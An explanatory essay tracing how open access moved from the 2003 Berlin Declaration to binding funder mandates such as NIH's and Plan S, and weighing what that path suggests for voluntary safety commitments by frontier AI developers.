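# From the Berlin Declaration on open access to funder mandates, and what that path suggests for voluntary AI safety commitments

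## Open access, voluntary AI commitments and the argument that compares them

Open access means that research is free to read online and, in the fuller sense, that readers also have permission to reuse it. In October 2003, a group of research organisations signed the *Berlin Declaration on Open Access to Knowledge in the Sciences and Humanities*, which said they would encourage their researchers to publish this way. *4 Defining Declarations in the History of Open Access*, a short history by the open access publisher MDPI, puts the number of signatories above 800 as of August 2026. Since 2003, many research funders and universities have gone from encouraging open access to requiring it, and researchers who do not comply now risk losing grant money from some funders.

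The companies that build the most capable AI models have also been signing promises, in their case about safety. Governments asked for many of these promises, but for the most part no law required them. The argument by analogy is that research organisations began with signatures and ended up with enforceable rules, so AI developers could too. Judging that argument takes some knowledge of academic publishing, because journals have unusual economics and almost every part of open access policy depends on them.

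### Who pays whom in research publishing

A researcher typically works for a university and pays for a project with a grant from a funder, which may be a government agency or a private foundation. When the project ends, the researcher writes an article and sends it to a journal, whose editor asks other specialists, called referees, to judge it in a process known as peer review. If the editor accepts the article, the author has traditionally signed the copyright over to the publisher, which sells subscriptions to university libraries.

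Journals pay few of the people who do this work. Peter Suber, a philosopher and open access advocate, notes in *Open Access Overview* (last revised in 2015) that scholarly journals have not paid authors since the first ones appeared in London and Paris in 1665. In most fields, referees and editors also donate their labour. *Paying for Publication with Peer Review* (2026) cites an estimate by Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe that reviewers spent over 100 million hours on journal peer review in 2020, and that US reviewers' time alone was worth more than $1.5 billion. Authors accept the arrangement because their careers depend on publishing articles.

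Universities therefore pay twice, as *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) puts it, once in salaries to produce the work and again in fees to read it. Citing studies from 2013 and 2015, the same paper reports that a small number of commercial publishers control more than half of all research output and earn operating margins above 30 percent. The paper proposes replacing journals altogether, so it is not a neutral source, but the double payment is hard to dispute. When Suber last revised his guide, subscription prices had risen nearly four times faster than inflation since 1986, while the internet had cut the cost of distributing another copy to almost nothing.

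Two things about this system made open access feasible. First, an author loses no income by giving an article away, whereas a novelist or musician would lose income by giving away their work. Second, universities and funders are "upstream from publishers", as Suber puts it, because they can settle with the author what will happen to an article before the author signs anything with a journal.

### Two routes to open access, and the embargo

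The term "open access" dates from February 2002, when sixteen people, including Suber, published a statement called the Budapest Open Access Initiative. Under their definition, anyone may read, download, copy, distribute, print, search or link to the full text of an article, and use it for any other lawful purpose, without financial, legal or technical barriers other than needing internet access. Authors keep control over the integrity of their work and the right to proper credit.

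That definition requires the removal of two barriers, price and permission. Many articles are free to read, but copyright still restricts their reuse. Suber borrows two terms from the free software movement to distinguish these cases: "gratis" means free of charge, and "libre" means free of charge with at least some permission to reuse. Any count of how much research is open depends on which meaning is used, since an article can be gratis without being libre.

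The Budapest group recommended two strategies, which advocates later named by colour.

In **green** open access, the author publishes in any journal that will take the article and also deposits a copy in a repository, a public online archive run by an institution or a funder. The copy may be a preprint, the version before peer review, or the accepted manuscript, which includes the referees' corrections but usually lacks the journal's editing and layout. Repositories do no peer review themselves. Depositing takes a few minutes and normally costs the author nothing, but an author who has signed away copyright needs the publisher's permission. Suber reports that more than 60 percent of surveyed publishers gave that permission in advance. Some funders and universities remove the need for permission by securing the rights first. Faculty at Harvard and MIT, for instance, have granted their universities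 a non-exclusive right to make their articles open.

In **gold** open access, the journal itself is free to read. A university or learned society may subsidize it, or the author's side may pay an article processing charge, a fee for each accepted article. "Author pays" is a poor name for this model. Suber reported that 70 percent of open access journals charged authors no fee, and that where journals did charge, the employer or funder usually paid, or the journal waived the fee. Those numbers are more than a decade old. *Paying for Publication with Peer Review*, by contrast, stresses that fees move the barrier from readers to authors and weigh most on scholars without grants.

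An embargo is a delay between publication and free availability. It exists to protect subscription income, because a library that needs this month's articles has to keep paying if the free copies arrive a year late. From 2008, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of biomedical research, required its researchers to submit each accepted manuscript to PubMed Central, a repository of the National Library of Medicine, but allowed an embargo of up to 12 months (NIH, *The National Institutes of Health Public Access Policy*, 2024). The 2024 policy removed the embargo, and NIH (2025) applied the new rule to manuscripts accepted on or after 1 July 2025.

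Depositing a paper is thus separate from making it public. A repository can keep its copy closed until the embargo ends, so a researcher may comply with a deposit rule on the first day while readers wait a year for access.

### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The word "frontier" has no fixed technical meaning. Sixteen organisations agreed to safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The text of those commitments in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, is titled *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. Because this definition is relative, an unchanged system can stop qualifying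 as frontier AI when other models improve.

The Seoul signatories each promised to publish a safety framework, a document on how the developer will assess and handle severe risks. A typical risk is that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The framework describes how the developer will test for the dangerous ability, what result would be unacceptable, and how it would respond, for example by tightening security around the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), restricting who can use it, or pausing its development. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update that November, counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced a framework, over half of them in 2025. The frameworks differ considerably. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, notes that Nvidia's and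 Cohere's frameworks emphasise risks in particular domains of use rather than catastrophic risks alone, and that xAI and Magic rely more than most on numerical benchmarks.

### Why governments have relied on promises

Legislation is slow, and the early voluntary commitments were meant to apply until it passed. When the White House (2023) announced a second group of company signatories that September, it described the commitments as steps companies could take "now" while the administration worked on regulation.

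Legislators were also short of evidence on which to base rules. According to a summary by the law firm Trowers, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found that AI capabilities are advancing faster than evidence about harms and effective safeguards. A detailed test written into statute may be obsolete within a year. The Seoul signatories similarly reserved the right to change their approaches because the science was still developing.

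US politics then became less favorable to regulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a second Trump administration worried that regulation would chill development and intent on winning a technological race with China. The states have been more willing to legislate, but there too the most demanding bills failed, while lighter ones that mirrored existing company practice became law. CSIS also finds that the companies prefer flexible frameworks that let them make the decisions, though it does not take this as proof that they want to do as little as possible.

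The US approach remained voluntary even after a scare in 2026. In April Anthropic restricted the release of a model, Mythos, that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House briefly considered making developers submit their most capable models for review before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the testing agreements that the government signed in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI a sharp change from the government's earlier approach. But CSIS notes that the executive order that followed in June set up only a voluntary scheme. In August Forlini (2026) reported that the White House would share the details of its vetting framework only with companies that might choose to take part. On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed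 what Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and interprets as a decision to stay with self-regulation.

Voluntary commitments are not the whole picture. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all legislated on frontier models.

### Five kinds of obligation

People in both fields use words like "commitment", "policy" and "mandate" loosely, but comparing the fields leads to mistakes if their meanings shift. Commitments, policies and mandates differ in whom they bind, who imposes them, and what happens after a breach.

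| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who imposes it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The signatory, to a shared aim | The signatory itself | Embarrassment, if anyone notices |
| Voluntary commitment | The signatory, to stated conduct of its own | The signatory itself, often at a government's request | Criticism and lost trust; no set penalty |
| Mandate | Those under the authority of the body that makes the rule | A funder, an institution or a legislature | Whatever the rule provides, which may be nothing |
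| Condition of funding | Whoever accepts the money | The funder, through the terms of the grant | Delayed or withheld payment, poorer prospects for the next grant |
| Law | Everyone within its scope, willing or not | A legislature | Penalties or orders that the state can enforce |

The distinction between a declaration and a voluntary commitment is the least clear of these. The Berlin signatories wrote that they "intend to make progress by encouraging" their researchers and grant recipients. Those researchers were the ones who had to change their habits, and most of them had signed nothing. An AI developer that promises to test its models is committing itself to act, and an outsider can at least ask whether it ran the tests.

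A firmly worded mandate can still have a weak effect. Harvard's open access policy, for example, lets authors opt out. A funder can back its mandate with money by making compliance a condition of its grants, as NIH does. Institutions that accept an NIH award agree to follow the agency's grants policy, as NIH's *Public Access* web pages explain, and the 2024 policy makes the institution responsible for compliance. If a paper is missing from PubMed Central, NIH can delay the next instalment of an existing grant, and it may weigh the breach when it decides on future funding. Suber insists that open access remains voluntary even here, since nobody has to take the grant. That is contractually correct, though a biomedical researcher with few other sources of money may not feel much of a choice.

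One rule can belong to several rows. The 2008 NIH policy was a mandate and a condition of funding, and it implemented a statute, Public Law 110-161, which Congress extended indefinitely the following year.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that President Trump called the September 2026 accord "morally binding". As the table defines the term, the accord is a voluntary commitment. The companies bound themselves to four steps, including internal controls and an independent external auditor, and Trump's word "morally" implies that the accord is not legally binding.

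### The argument in four premises

With those distinctions in place, the argument from open access to AI safety looks like this:

1. Open access moved from a signed declaration to binding mandates.
2. The declaration helped bring this about.
3. Enforceable requirements, more than signatures, changed what researchers did.
4. AI commitments have counterparts to the features that did the work, or someone could supply them.

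Conclusion: AI commitments can follow a similar path.

The first premise is about the order of events, and most of it can be settled with dated documents that show which bodies required what, from when, and with what sanction. The claim that the declaration helped bring about the mandates is harder to test, because they might have come without it. Testing it requires examining what else was pushing funders in the same direction.

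The declaration could have helped by moving the heads of institutions to write rules, even though it was enforcement of those rules, more than signatures, that moved researchers to deposit papers. MDPI's history, which comes from a company that makes its money from open access, roughly matches this account. In it, each declaration built on the one before, none forced anybody to publish openly, and funders closed the gap because they had financial leverage over researchers.

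A reader could also accept that enforcement increased open access but deny that the declaration contributed. Open access would then still be evidence that binding rules change behaviour, but it would give no reason to think that collecting signatures from AI companies makes such rules more likely.

The premise about counterparts links open access to AI, and it contains two claims of different strength. The first is that AI commitments already have something like a grant condition behind them, which can be checked against existing contracts, agencies and laws. The second is that someone could supply such a condition. This claim is looser, and it is of little use unless it names who would do so and what leverage they would have over the developer. The text of the September accord leaves the possibility open: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." The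 conclusion is correspondingly modest, since it concerns what AI commitments can become and does not predict that they will.

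## What institutions promised when they signed the Berlin Declaration

The *Berlin Declaration* came out of a three-day conference in October 2003. The Max Planck Society, a large German research organisation, held it at Harnack House in Berlin with a project to put European cultural heritage online. In an announcement that appears in the Max Planck Society's *Berlin Open Access Conferences*, the organisers promised work on an open access policy and "blueprints" for sustainable alternatives to existing publishing. More than 120 people came, and 19 organisations signed a short text on 22 October that contained no blueprint. The text defines open access strictly, but the intentions it lists are undemanding.

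### The two conditions

For a piece of work to count as open access under the declaration, two things have to be true of it.

1. **Licence.** The author and the rights holder give all users a free, irrevocable, worldwide right of access. They also license everyone to copy, use, distribute and publicly display the work, and to make and distribute derivative works, in any digital medium and for any "responsible purpose". Users have to credit the author, and may print small numbers of copies for personal use.
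2. **Deposit.** A complete version of the work, with its supplementary materials and a copy of the licence, goes into at least one online repository. A university, learned society, government agency or other well-established organisation has to maintain that repository, with open distribution and long-term archiving among its aims.

The Berlin Declaration's definition requires what Suber calls libre open access, and also requires that the work be deposited in a repository. A manuscript that anyone can read in a repository doesn't qualify if nobody may reuse it, nor does an openly licensed article that nobody has deposited. The definition covers raw data, source materials, digital images and scholarly multimedia as well as journal articles, which helps explain why museums and archives could sign.

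The declaration's conditions define open access but don't require anyone to provide it, much as a legal definition of organic food controls what a shop may label organic without requiring it to sell any.

### The five intentions

The signatories' own undertakings come later in the text, after the words "we intend to make progress by". The English version prevails over translations, so its verbs deserve a close look. The signatories intended to make progress by:

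1. *encouraging* their researchers and grant recipients to publish according to open access principles;
2. *encouraging* holders of cultural heritage to put their resources on the internet;
3. *developing* ways to evaluate open access contributions and online journals, so as to maintain standards of quality;
4. *advocating* that promotion and tenure evaluations recognise open access publication;
5. *advocating* the merit of contributions to open access infrastructure, such as software tools and metadata.

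An institution can encourage and advocate just by talking. A university president who sent staff one email a year praising open access would arguably have kept the first promise, and nothing in the text would show otherwise. The commitment to "developing" comes closest to requiring a product, but it covers ways to evaluate papers and journals, not the signatories' own progress.

The fourth intention is the oddest because it commits universities only to argue that promotion decisions should recognize open access publishing, when they could have changed their own criteria. The same wording also had to suit library associations, which don't promote professors and could only argue for the change.

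The declaration sets no deadline and no target for the share of papers to make open. Signatories have no duty to report, nobody is responsible for checking on them, and they face no penalty for inaction. The word "enforcement" appears once, in the licence condition, and concerns readers rather than institutions. The signatories expected "community standards" to ensure that readers credited authors.

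Slightly firmer commitments developed alongside the declaration's text. The first signatories agreed to hold regular follow-up conferences, and a later Max Planck Society poster described all signatories as committed to this "Berlin Process". At the third conference, in Southampton in 2005, the institutions present reported on what they had done. This put mild pressure on organisations that sent a delegate, and presumably very little on those that didn't. In 2013, a separate mission statement for the tenth anniversary set a numerical goal of open access to 90 percent of research.

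### Who signed

The Helmholtz Association's copy of the *Berlin Declaration* lists 19 signatories and the offices they held. Seven signed on behalf of German research organisations: the Max Planck, Fraunhofer, Helmholtz and Leibniz organisations, which run research institutes; the German Research Foundation, the country's main research funder; the association of university heads; and the national science council. The heads of the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and INSERM, its medical counterpart, also signed. Robert Schlögl of the Max Planck Society told Stafford, in *Open access Europe*, that the signatories included all the major research institutes in both countries.

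The remaining signatories included a learned academy with members from across Europe, the Central European University, the Open Society Institute (which had convened the Budapest meeting), the state art collections of Dresden, the German library association and the education minister of the Canary Islands.

These organisations had very different amounts of power over the people whose habits they hoped to change. The Max Planck Society and the CNRS employed large numbers of scientists, and the German Research Foundation funded the projects of many more. All three could have set rules for those scientists, but by signing they promised only to try to influence them. The librarians who signed made the same promise, and they could do little more than that.

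Institutions could easily join later. The Max Planck Society invited governments, universities, funders, libraries, museums and learned societies that "share the vision" to contact its president, and did not ask them to have an open access policy first.

More funders signed the declaration. Suber (2005) recorded that the Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research (NWO), the main Dutch funder, signed that May along with four Dutch universities and JISC, a British body that supports digital technology in higher education. Delft University of Technology signed within days. The Swiss National Science Foundation signed jointly with four other Swiss organisations, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss scientists sign up to open access*.

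Two of the most important biomedical funders, the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, were not among the original 19 signatories. Wellcome had published its own position statement on open access earlier that month, before the Declaration was issued. The excerpts in *Wellcome Trust supports open access* (2003) show that the Trust worried publishers' strategies might limit access to research it had funded. It called open access "a public benefit to be encouraged wherever possible", and "encouraged" is no stronger than the verb in the Declaration.

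### From 19 signatures to more than 800

The Max Planck Society keeps the official list of signatories, which had 828 names in March 2026. In the society's *Bye Bye Open Access* (2024), its departing open access officer recalled watching the first 19 organisations sign. Stevan Harnad, a prominent open access advocate, counted 55 signatories in *The Implementation of the Berlin Declaration on Open Access* (2005). In November 2011, Knowledgespeak's *Thirty three North American institutions endorse Berlin Declaration on Open Access* reported that the new signatories were joining "nearly 300 more". The Max Planck Institute for Chemistry's *Momentum for free online access to research findings* (2013) and *Open Access* (Botz, 2014), a slide presentation on the Max Planck Society's policies, also give counts.

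| Date | Signatories | Average number added per year since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| October 2003 | 19 | |
| March 2005 | 55 | about 26 |
| November 2011 | about 330 | about 41 |
| November 2013 | more than 460 | about 65 |
| October 2014 | 479 | about 20 |
| November 2022 | 769 | about 36 |
| March 2026 | 828 | about 18 |

The newcomers included Harvard, Duke and Oberlin College, which signed with a North American group in 2011. The Holocaust memorial Yad Vashem and the Prussian Cultural Heritage Foundation were due to join around the declaration's tenth anniversary. The 479 organisations Botz counted came from 74 countries, but 356 were European and only 15 were Asian.

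### Harnad's complaint

On the day of the signing, Harnad (2003), in *Berlin Declaration on Open Access*, called the declaration "a historically important step" and told his mailing list that the institutions had "signed their commitment to open access". He soon wanted more than a show of solidarity. On Christmas Day he circulated *Draft letter for institutions to sign to implement Berlin Declaration* (2003), which he meant as a commitment to provide open access. An institution that signed it would adopt a policy under which its researchers published in a suitable open access journal if one existed, and otherwise put a copy of the article online themselves.

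By March 2005, Harnad's settled objection was that signing the declaration meant favouring "the abstract principle" of open access. It did not commit an institution to providing any, or tell it what steps to take. He reprinted the key sentence with question marks after the vague words. The signatories would encourage researchers to "publish" (in what sense?) their "work" (which work?) according to the "principles" (which ones?) of open access. He suggested replacing "encourage" with "require" and "work" with "research articles".

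The Southampton conference recommended that institutions require deposit, but nobody added this to the declaration. As the Open Access Directory's *Declarations in support of OA* explains, institutions that wanted to follow the recommendation didn't need to sign again and could register their policies elsewhere. A university that joins today therefore signs the 2003 wording. Four years after Southampton, Harnad (2009), in *Re: Heidelberg Humanities Hocus-Pocus*, was still saying that signing meant endorsing "a vague piety", and predicted that history would judge the declaration a good idea and a lost opportunity. He was answering Hans Falk Hoffmann of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, who had accused him of "cheap polemics".

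Harnad is plainly right about the wording, as the five intentions show, but some signatories went well beyond the declaration. CERN signed in May 2004, and Harnad himself reported the following March that its authors had made 60 percent of its research openly available by depositing it. According to Botz, the Max Planck Society had been covering publication charges through agreements with open access publishers since 2003, and its institutes had to describe their open access efforts in their status reports. Its internal rules were still soft in 2014, though: publicly funded results "should be made freely available wherever possible". An outsider could not tell from the list of signatories which ones had gone further.

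### Did the vagueness buy signatures?

A sensible reply to Harnad is that a vague text can attract signatories that a strict one would scare away. The head of an institution can endorse a principle in an afternoon, but promising that every researcher will deposit every article may require the faculty's agreement and a lawyer's view on copyright. A strict declaration might have attracted only a few enthusiasts, whereas 800 names make open access look like the normal position of a respectable institution.

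The growth figures are compatible with this but can't establish it alone, because they show how one vague text fared, and there was no strict Berlin Declaration to compare it with. The closest comparison is Harnad's own list of institutions that had committed to a policy. When the Swedish Association of Higher Education decided to sign the Berlin text, Harnad (2004), in *Re: Berlin Declaration on Open Access*, welcomed the news and added that "rather fewer institutions" had adopted the practice than had endorsed the principle. That supports the reply, although the comparison is slightly unfair because the Declaration had the backing of the Max Planck Society, while Harnad promoted his list through a mailing list.

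A later comparison, however, suggests that a more specific text does not necessarily put institutions off signing. In March 2016 the Max Planck Society and others launched OA2020, an initiative to move the money that libraries spend on subscriptions into open access publishing. Its founding statement had a narrower aim than the Berlin text, and OA2020 promised a roadmap with "specific steps and milestones". By the dates in the Max Planck Society's *Signatoren*, close to 90 organisations had signed within 16 months, compared with 55 for the Berlin Declaration at about the same point after its launch. OA2020 had the advantage of an established network, and many of its first signatories, including NWO and the German Research Foundation, had already signed the Berlin Declaration. It was also only an "expression of interest", so the comparison offers little evidence about how institutions would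 respond to a binding text.

The declaration's vagueness can't explain why it gained about 65 signatories a year between 2011 and 2013 but fewer than 20 a year recently, because the text was equally vague throughout. Events probably explain more, since someone had to recruit institutions and a conference gave them a date to sign by. CERN signed during a follow-up conference it hosted, the signatures of 33 North American institutions were announced alongside the first such conference in the United States, and several German museums and archives timed their signatures for the declaration's anniversary.

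When the mathematicians of Zuse Institute Berlin (2023) signed, they noted that posting their papers openly was already standard practice in their field. An institution like that could have signed a much stricter text. Institutions that would sign only a vague text were unwilling, or not yet able, to promise more, so their signatures are the weakest evidence of what signatories would do later.

Rough figures from the first decade suggest that signatures and publishing habits were only loosely connected. In his draft letter of 2003, Harnad estimated that about 5 percent of articles appeared in open access journals. Ten years later, Ulrich Pöschl, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry, put the share at about 10 percent of the scientific literature. Neither estimate includes articles deposited in repositories, so both understate how much was free to read. The number of signatories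 grew more than twentyfold in that time, while the journals' share only doubled. Peter Gruss, who had signed for the Max Planck Society in 2003, said at the anniversary that open access was still less well established than he would wish. His successor, Martin Stratmann, took office the following year. In *Welcome Address*, Stratmann (2023) recalled concluding at the time, "We do not need another declaration".

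## How funders and institutions turned encouragement into requirement

Swan, Gargouri and colleagues (2015), in *Open Access Policy*, trace the oldest open access mandate to 2002, a year before the Berlin Declaration, when the School of Electronics and Computer Science at the University of Southampton began requiring its researchers to deposit their articles. That mandate covered only the school's own staff, but from 2005 organisations that controlled far more people and money began introducing requirements too. Over the next twenty years, many of them replaced "encourage" and "request" with "require" in their policies.

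| Date | Who acted | On what authority | Who had to comply | Change in wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2005 | Delegates at the Berlin 3 conference | None; they could only recommend | Nobody | From "encourage" to "require" deposit |
| 2005 | Wellcome Trust | Control over its own grants | Its grant holders | From "encouraged" to mandatory |
| May 2005 | NIH | Its own policy | Nobody | Researchers "requested" to deposit |
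| April 2008 | US Congress, through NIH | Section 218 of a spending act | NIH-funded researchers and NIH staff | From "requested" to "shall require" |
| 2014 | European Union | Terms of Horizon 2020 grants | Grant recipients | Open access mandatory for peer-reviewed publications |
| January 2021 | Members of cOAlition S | Each member's own grant terms | Their grant holders | Open access now immediate |
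| July 2025 | NIH, after White House guidance | The existing statute and federal rights in funded work | NIH-funded researchers and NIH staff | From "within 12 months" to "without embargo" |

### The Southampton recommendation

The third Berlin conference met in Southampton from 28 February to 1 March 2005. Alma Swan, who studied researchers' publishing habits, presented the results of two international surveys there. Harnad reported that only about a quarter of researchers were providing open access to their work, and that most knew very little about open access. But 79 percent said they would willingly deposit their articles if their employer or funder required it.

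The result seems odd, because those researchers could have deposited their articles already. Harnad thought the only real obstacle was a few minutes of typing, which busy people presumably put off until it becomes part of the job. A sceptic could reply that survey respondents give up nothing by agreeing to a hypothetical rule. The survey still gave administrators who feared a faculty revolt a figure to cite.

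The delegates acted on Swan's finding. They recommended that institutions "implement a policy to require their researchers to deposit a copy" of every published article, according to the Max Planck Society's *Berlin 3, Southampton 2005*. For open access journals, they kept the old verb, recommending that institutions "encourage" researchers to publish in them where a suitable journal existed, and support them in doing so.

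Harnad's report explains why the delegates treated the two differently. Institutions that had filled their repositories told the meeting that they treated deposit as an administrative task, like handing in an annual report in a set format. They required staff to deposit the text and only encouraged them to make it public, so an institution could adopt the requirement without first settling every question about publishers' permission.

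The conference could not compel anyone, but some of those attending worked for organisations that could act on its advice. The delegates agreed the wording together, and Robert Terry of the Wellcome Trust typed it.

### Wellcome and the British research councils

Wellcome spends its own money, so it didn't need to wait for a legislature before requiring the open access it had encouraged in its 2003 statement. Swan and colleagues date its mandate, the first by any research funder, to 2005, the year the policy appeared. Funders often announce a rule before they apply it, so some Wellcome researchers may not have had to deposit articles that year.

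In his March 2005 report, Harnad complained that Wellcome had copied the delay in NIH's new policy, which could make readers wait a year for an article. He called this "Back Access". His objection shows that a funder can turn encouragement into a requirement and still require less than advocates want.

In 2004, a House of Commons select committee recommended that all UK institutions require their researchers to deposit articles in institutional repositories immediately. After the government declined, the research councils, the public bodies that award research grants, began to draft their own policy. One of them, CCLRC, had already introduced a deposit policy by the time of the Southampton meeting. Harnad thought the other councils might well require deposit even though the government had refused to.

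British funders depended little on legislation. The committee could only recommend a national rule, and ministers could decline to impose one, but a research council could still set conditions for the people who received its grants.

### How an NIH request became a legal duty

NIH moved more slowly. It held three public meetings in 2004 and in September proposed asking researchers to make their papers public within six months of publication. It received more than 6,000 comments, 66 percent of which favoured the six-month limit. NIH nevertheless settled on 12 months, a decision that NIH (2009) later attributed to "deference to concerns from some members of the publishing community". Harnad's account is harsher. He writes that Congress had recommended a six-month delay and that NIH weakened the recommendation when implementing it.

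The policy, which took effect on 2 May 2005, stated that investigators "are requested to submit" their accepted manuscripts to PubMed Central (reprinted in NIH 2008). To encourage submissions, NIH staff held dozens of meetings and exchanged hundreds of letters with universities, publishers, scientific societies and patient groups. They also built an online system through which publishers could submit manuscripts in bulk for their authors. By the end of 2007, NIH had collected only 19 percent of the papers it was aiming for, and it concluded that a voluntary policy would not achieve its goals.

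The Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2008, a large spending bill, became law in December 2007. Section 218, a single sentence, provides that the director of NIH "shall require that all investigators funded by the NIH submit" their final peer-reviewed manuscripts to PubMed Central when a journal accepts them. The section kept the 12-month limit on embargoes and required NIH to carry out the policy "in a manner consistent with copyright law".

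Read literally, the section binds only the director, who "shall" in turn "require" researchers to comply. This made the new policy harder to undo than the old one. NIH had written the 2005 request on its own initiative and could have changed it the same way, but a director who wanted to go back to asking would now need Congress to change the law. Congress first attached the duty to a single year's funding and then extended it indefinitely.

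Researchers encountered the statute in their grant paperwork. NIH issued the revised policy on 11 January 2008 and applied it to papers that journals accepted from 7 April. From 25 May, anyone who cited their own NIH-funded paper in a grant application or progress report had to include its PubMed Central or submission number. NIH made compliance "a term and condition of the grant award", put the same requirement into its research contracts and applied the policy to its own scientists. Researchers and their institutions had to ensure that any copyright agreement with a publisher allowed deposit.

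When NIH invited comments that spring, most of the 613 it received supported the policy. Many asked for a shorter embargo, and some wanted none. NIH replied that the act set the maximum at 12 months, though copyright holders could release papers sooner. The act, which had also made deposit compulsory, thus gave NIH a reason to leave the embargo unchanged for the time being.

### Horizon 2020: a rule for grant holders, advice for governments

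The European Union made open access compulsory in Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020, which had a budget of about €80 billion. According to Swan and colleagues, all peer-reviewed publications from the programme had to be open access. Green open access was enough to comply, and researchers could use their grants to pay the fees that some open access journals charged. The policy did not cover scholarly books, and the EU began with a pilot for research data.

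In July 2012 the European Commission also recommended that member states adopt similar open access policies of their own, but a recommendation has no binding force in EU law. The Commission could require open access from researchers who took Horizon 2020 money because it set the terms of that funding, but it had no such control over how national funders spent national budgets.

### How far requirements had spread by 2015

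Swan and colleagues followed the growth of these policies through ROARMAP, a registry that the University of Southampton set up in 2004. The "M" originally stood for "Material", as in "Material Archiving Policies", but by mid-2014 it stood for "Mandatory". A project to rebuild the registry then added many policies that requested deposit but did not require it, and the name changed again, to "Mandates and Archiving Policies".

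In March 2015 the registry contained 663 policies. Of these, 381 required deposit, 140 requested it, and nearly all the rest did not specify.

| Who made the policy | Policies | Policies that required deposit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funders | 72 | 49 | 68% |
| Research institutions, including departments and consortia | 538 | 310 | 58% |
| Organisations that both fund and carry out research | 53 | 22 | 42% |
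| All | 663 | 381 | 57% |

Funders were somewhat more likely than universities to require deposit, perhaps because a funder can add a grant condition without having to persuade a faculty. But universities and their departments had written most of the mandates, so the change did not come only from large funders imposing rules from above. The policies were also concentrated in Europe, which had 59 percent of them and about a quarter of the world's researchers.

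Only two of the 663 policies required researchers to publish in open access journals, while many others recommended or permitted it as an alternative to deposit. In practice, policymakers took the same position as the Southampton delegates, requiring deposit and, at most, encouraging publication in open access journals.

The number of policies listed in ROARMAP nearly doubled within a year, from about 375 in mid-2014, but most of the increase came from a worldwide search for unregistered policies, many of which had existed for some time. About 5 percent of the entries were still drafts. The total also counts a university department the same as a funder with billions to spend, so it is a better guide to how many organisations had acted than to how much research their rules covered.

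Swan and Harnad, two of the report's four authors, also advocated mandates. Their advocacy matters less for a count of published policies than it would for a judgement about the policies' benefits, and the project team asked repository managers to check its classifications. The report also acknowledges that many policies were "apparently ineffective" at delivering open access.

### Plan S and the return of flexibility

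Researchers often have grants from several funders, and Swan and colleagues warned that conflicting rules would make researchers less willing to comply. In 2018 twelve organisations formed cOAlition S, a group of research funders with a shared set of principles called Plan S. They agreed that the research they paid for should be free to read as soon as it was published, which ruled out the year-long wait that NIH still allowed.

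The coalition originally planned for the rules to apply from 2020. Akst's *Open-Access Program Plan S Relaxes Rules* reports that in May 2019 it delayed them by a year after researchers objected that the first date was too ambitious. Plan S took effect in January 2021. The Publication Plan's *Plan S drives Science journals to adopt compliant open access policy* (2021) describes subscription journals changing their policies in response, so Plan S also affected publishers that had not signed any commitment.

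Formally, cOAlition S has no more power over a researcher than the Berlin conference had. Karatzia (2026), in *Annual Review 2025*, calls it "an informal alliance" of organisations that have "publicly expressed their intention" to work towards the Plan S principles, and each member remains responsible for its own policy. This language is close to the Berlin Declaration's, but the members of cOAlition S intended to change the conditions of researchers' funding, not just encourage them.

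This arrangement helped the coalition grow to 28 funders, some as far from its European base as Zambia and Australia, because each could fit the principles to its own circumstances. It also let members later agree to be less strict. In cOAlition S's *Strategy 2026-2030* (2025), they kept immediate open access as their goal but wrote that their engagement would "extend beyond mandates and funding conditions", because no single model could meet every need. They gave rising costs as one reason. Universities were struggling to afford publishing agreements, and article fees put researchers at poorer institutions at a disadvantage.

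Outside observers saw the new strategy as a retreat. Science's *After Coalition S disrupted scientific publishing, new plan retreats from strict requirements* (2025) describes it as having "no teeth", and quotes Stefanie Haustein, an information scientist at the University of Ottawa, who had hoped for "something more disruptive". The coalition's own announcement was more upbeat, with Mari Sundli Tveit, chair of its leaders' group, saying the funders remained "determined to accelerate full and immediate Open Access" while recognising "multiple pathways" to it (cOAlition S, 2025).

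"No teeth" is a fair description of the joint strategy, but the coalition had always relied on its members for enforcement, and several of them tightened their own rules in 2025. In February, Portugal's national science funder, FCT, began requiring authors to keep the rights to their accepted manuscripts and deposit them immediately, even if the journal version is behind a paywall. In April, Research Ireland launched an interim policy requiring immediate open access under a licence that allows reuse. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, announced that its scientists would have to post an initial preprint and then a revised one. All three policies either predate the November strategy or were prepared alongside it, so they are weak evidence of what members will do next.

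By June 2026 the coalition had a new director, Curt Rice, and its members were reviewing the Plan S principles. The review could loosen the common standard even if every funder kept its mandate. Funders can usually remove a grant condition by the same procedure they used to add it. Plan S therefore doesn't fit well with the way advocates sometimes picture the history of open access, as a series of steps that each strengthen an obligation and are hard to reverse.

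### NIH ends the embargo

NIH's policy has tended to become stricter over time. In August 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued guidance to every federal agency that funds research, expecting them to end the 12-month embargo. NIH published a plan in February 2023 and a draft policy in June 2024, received written comments from 144 respondents, and issued the final version, without the embargo, that December.

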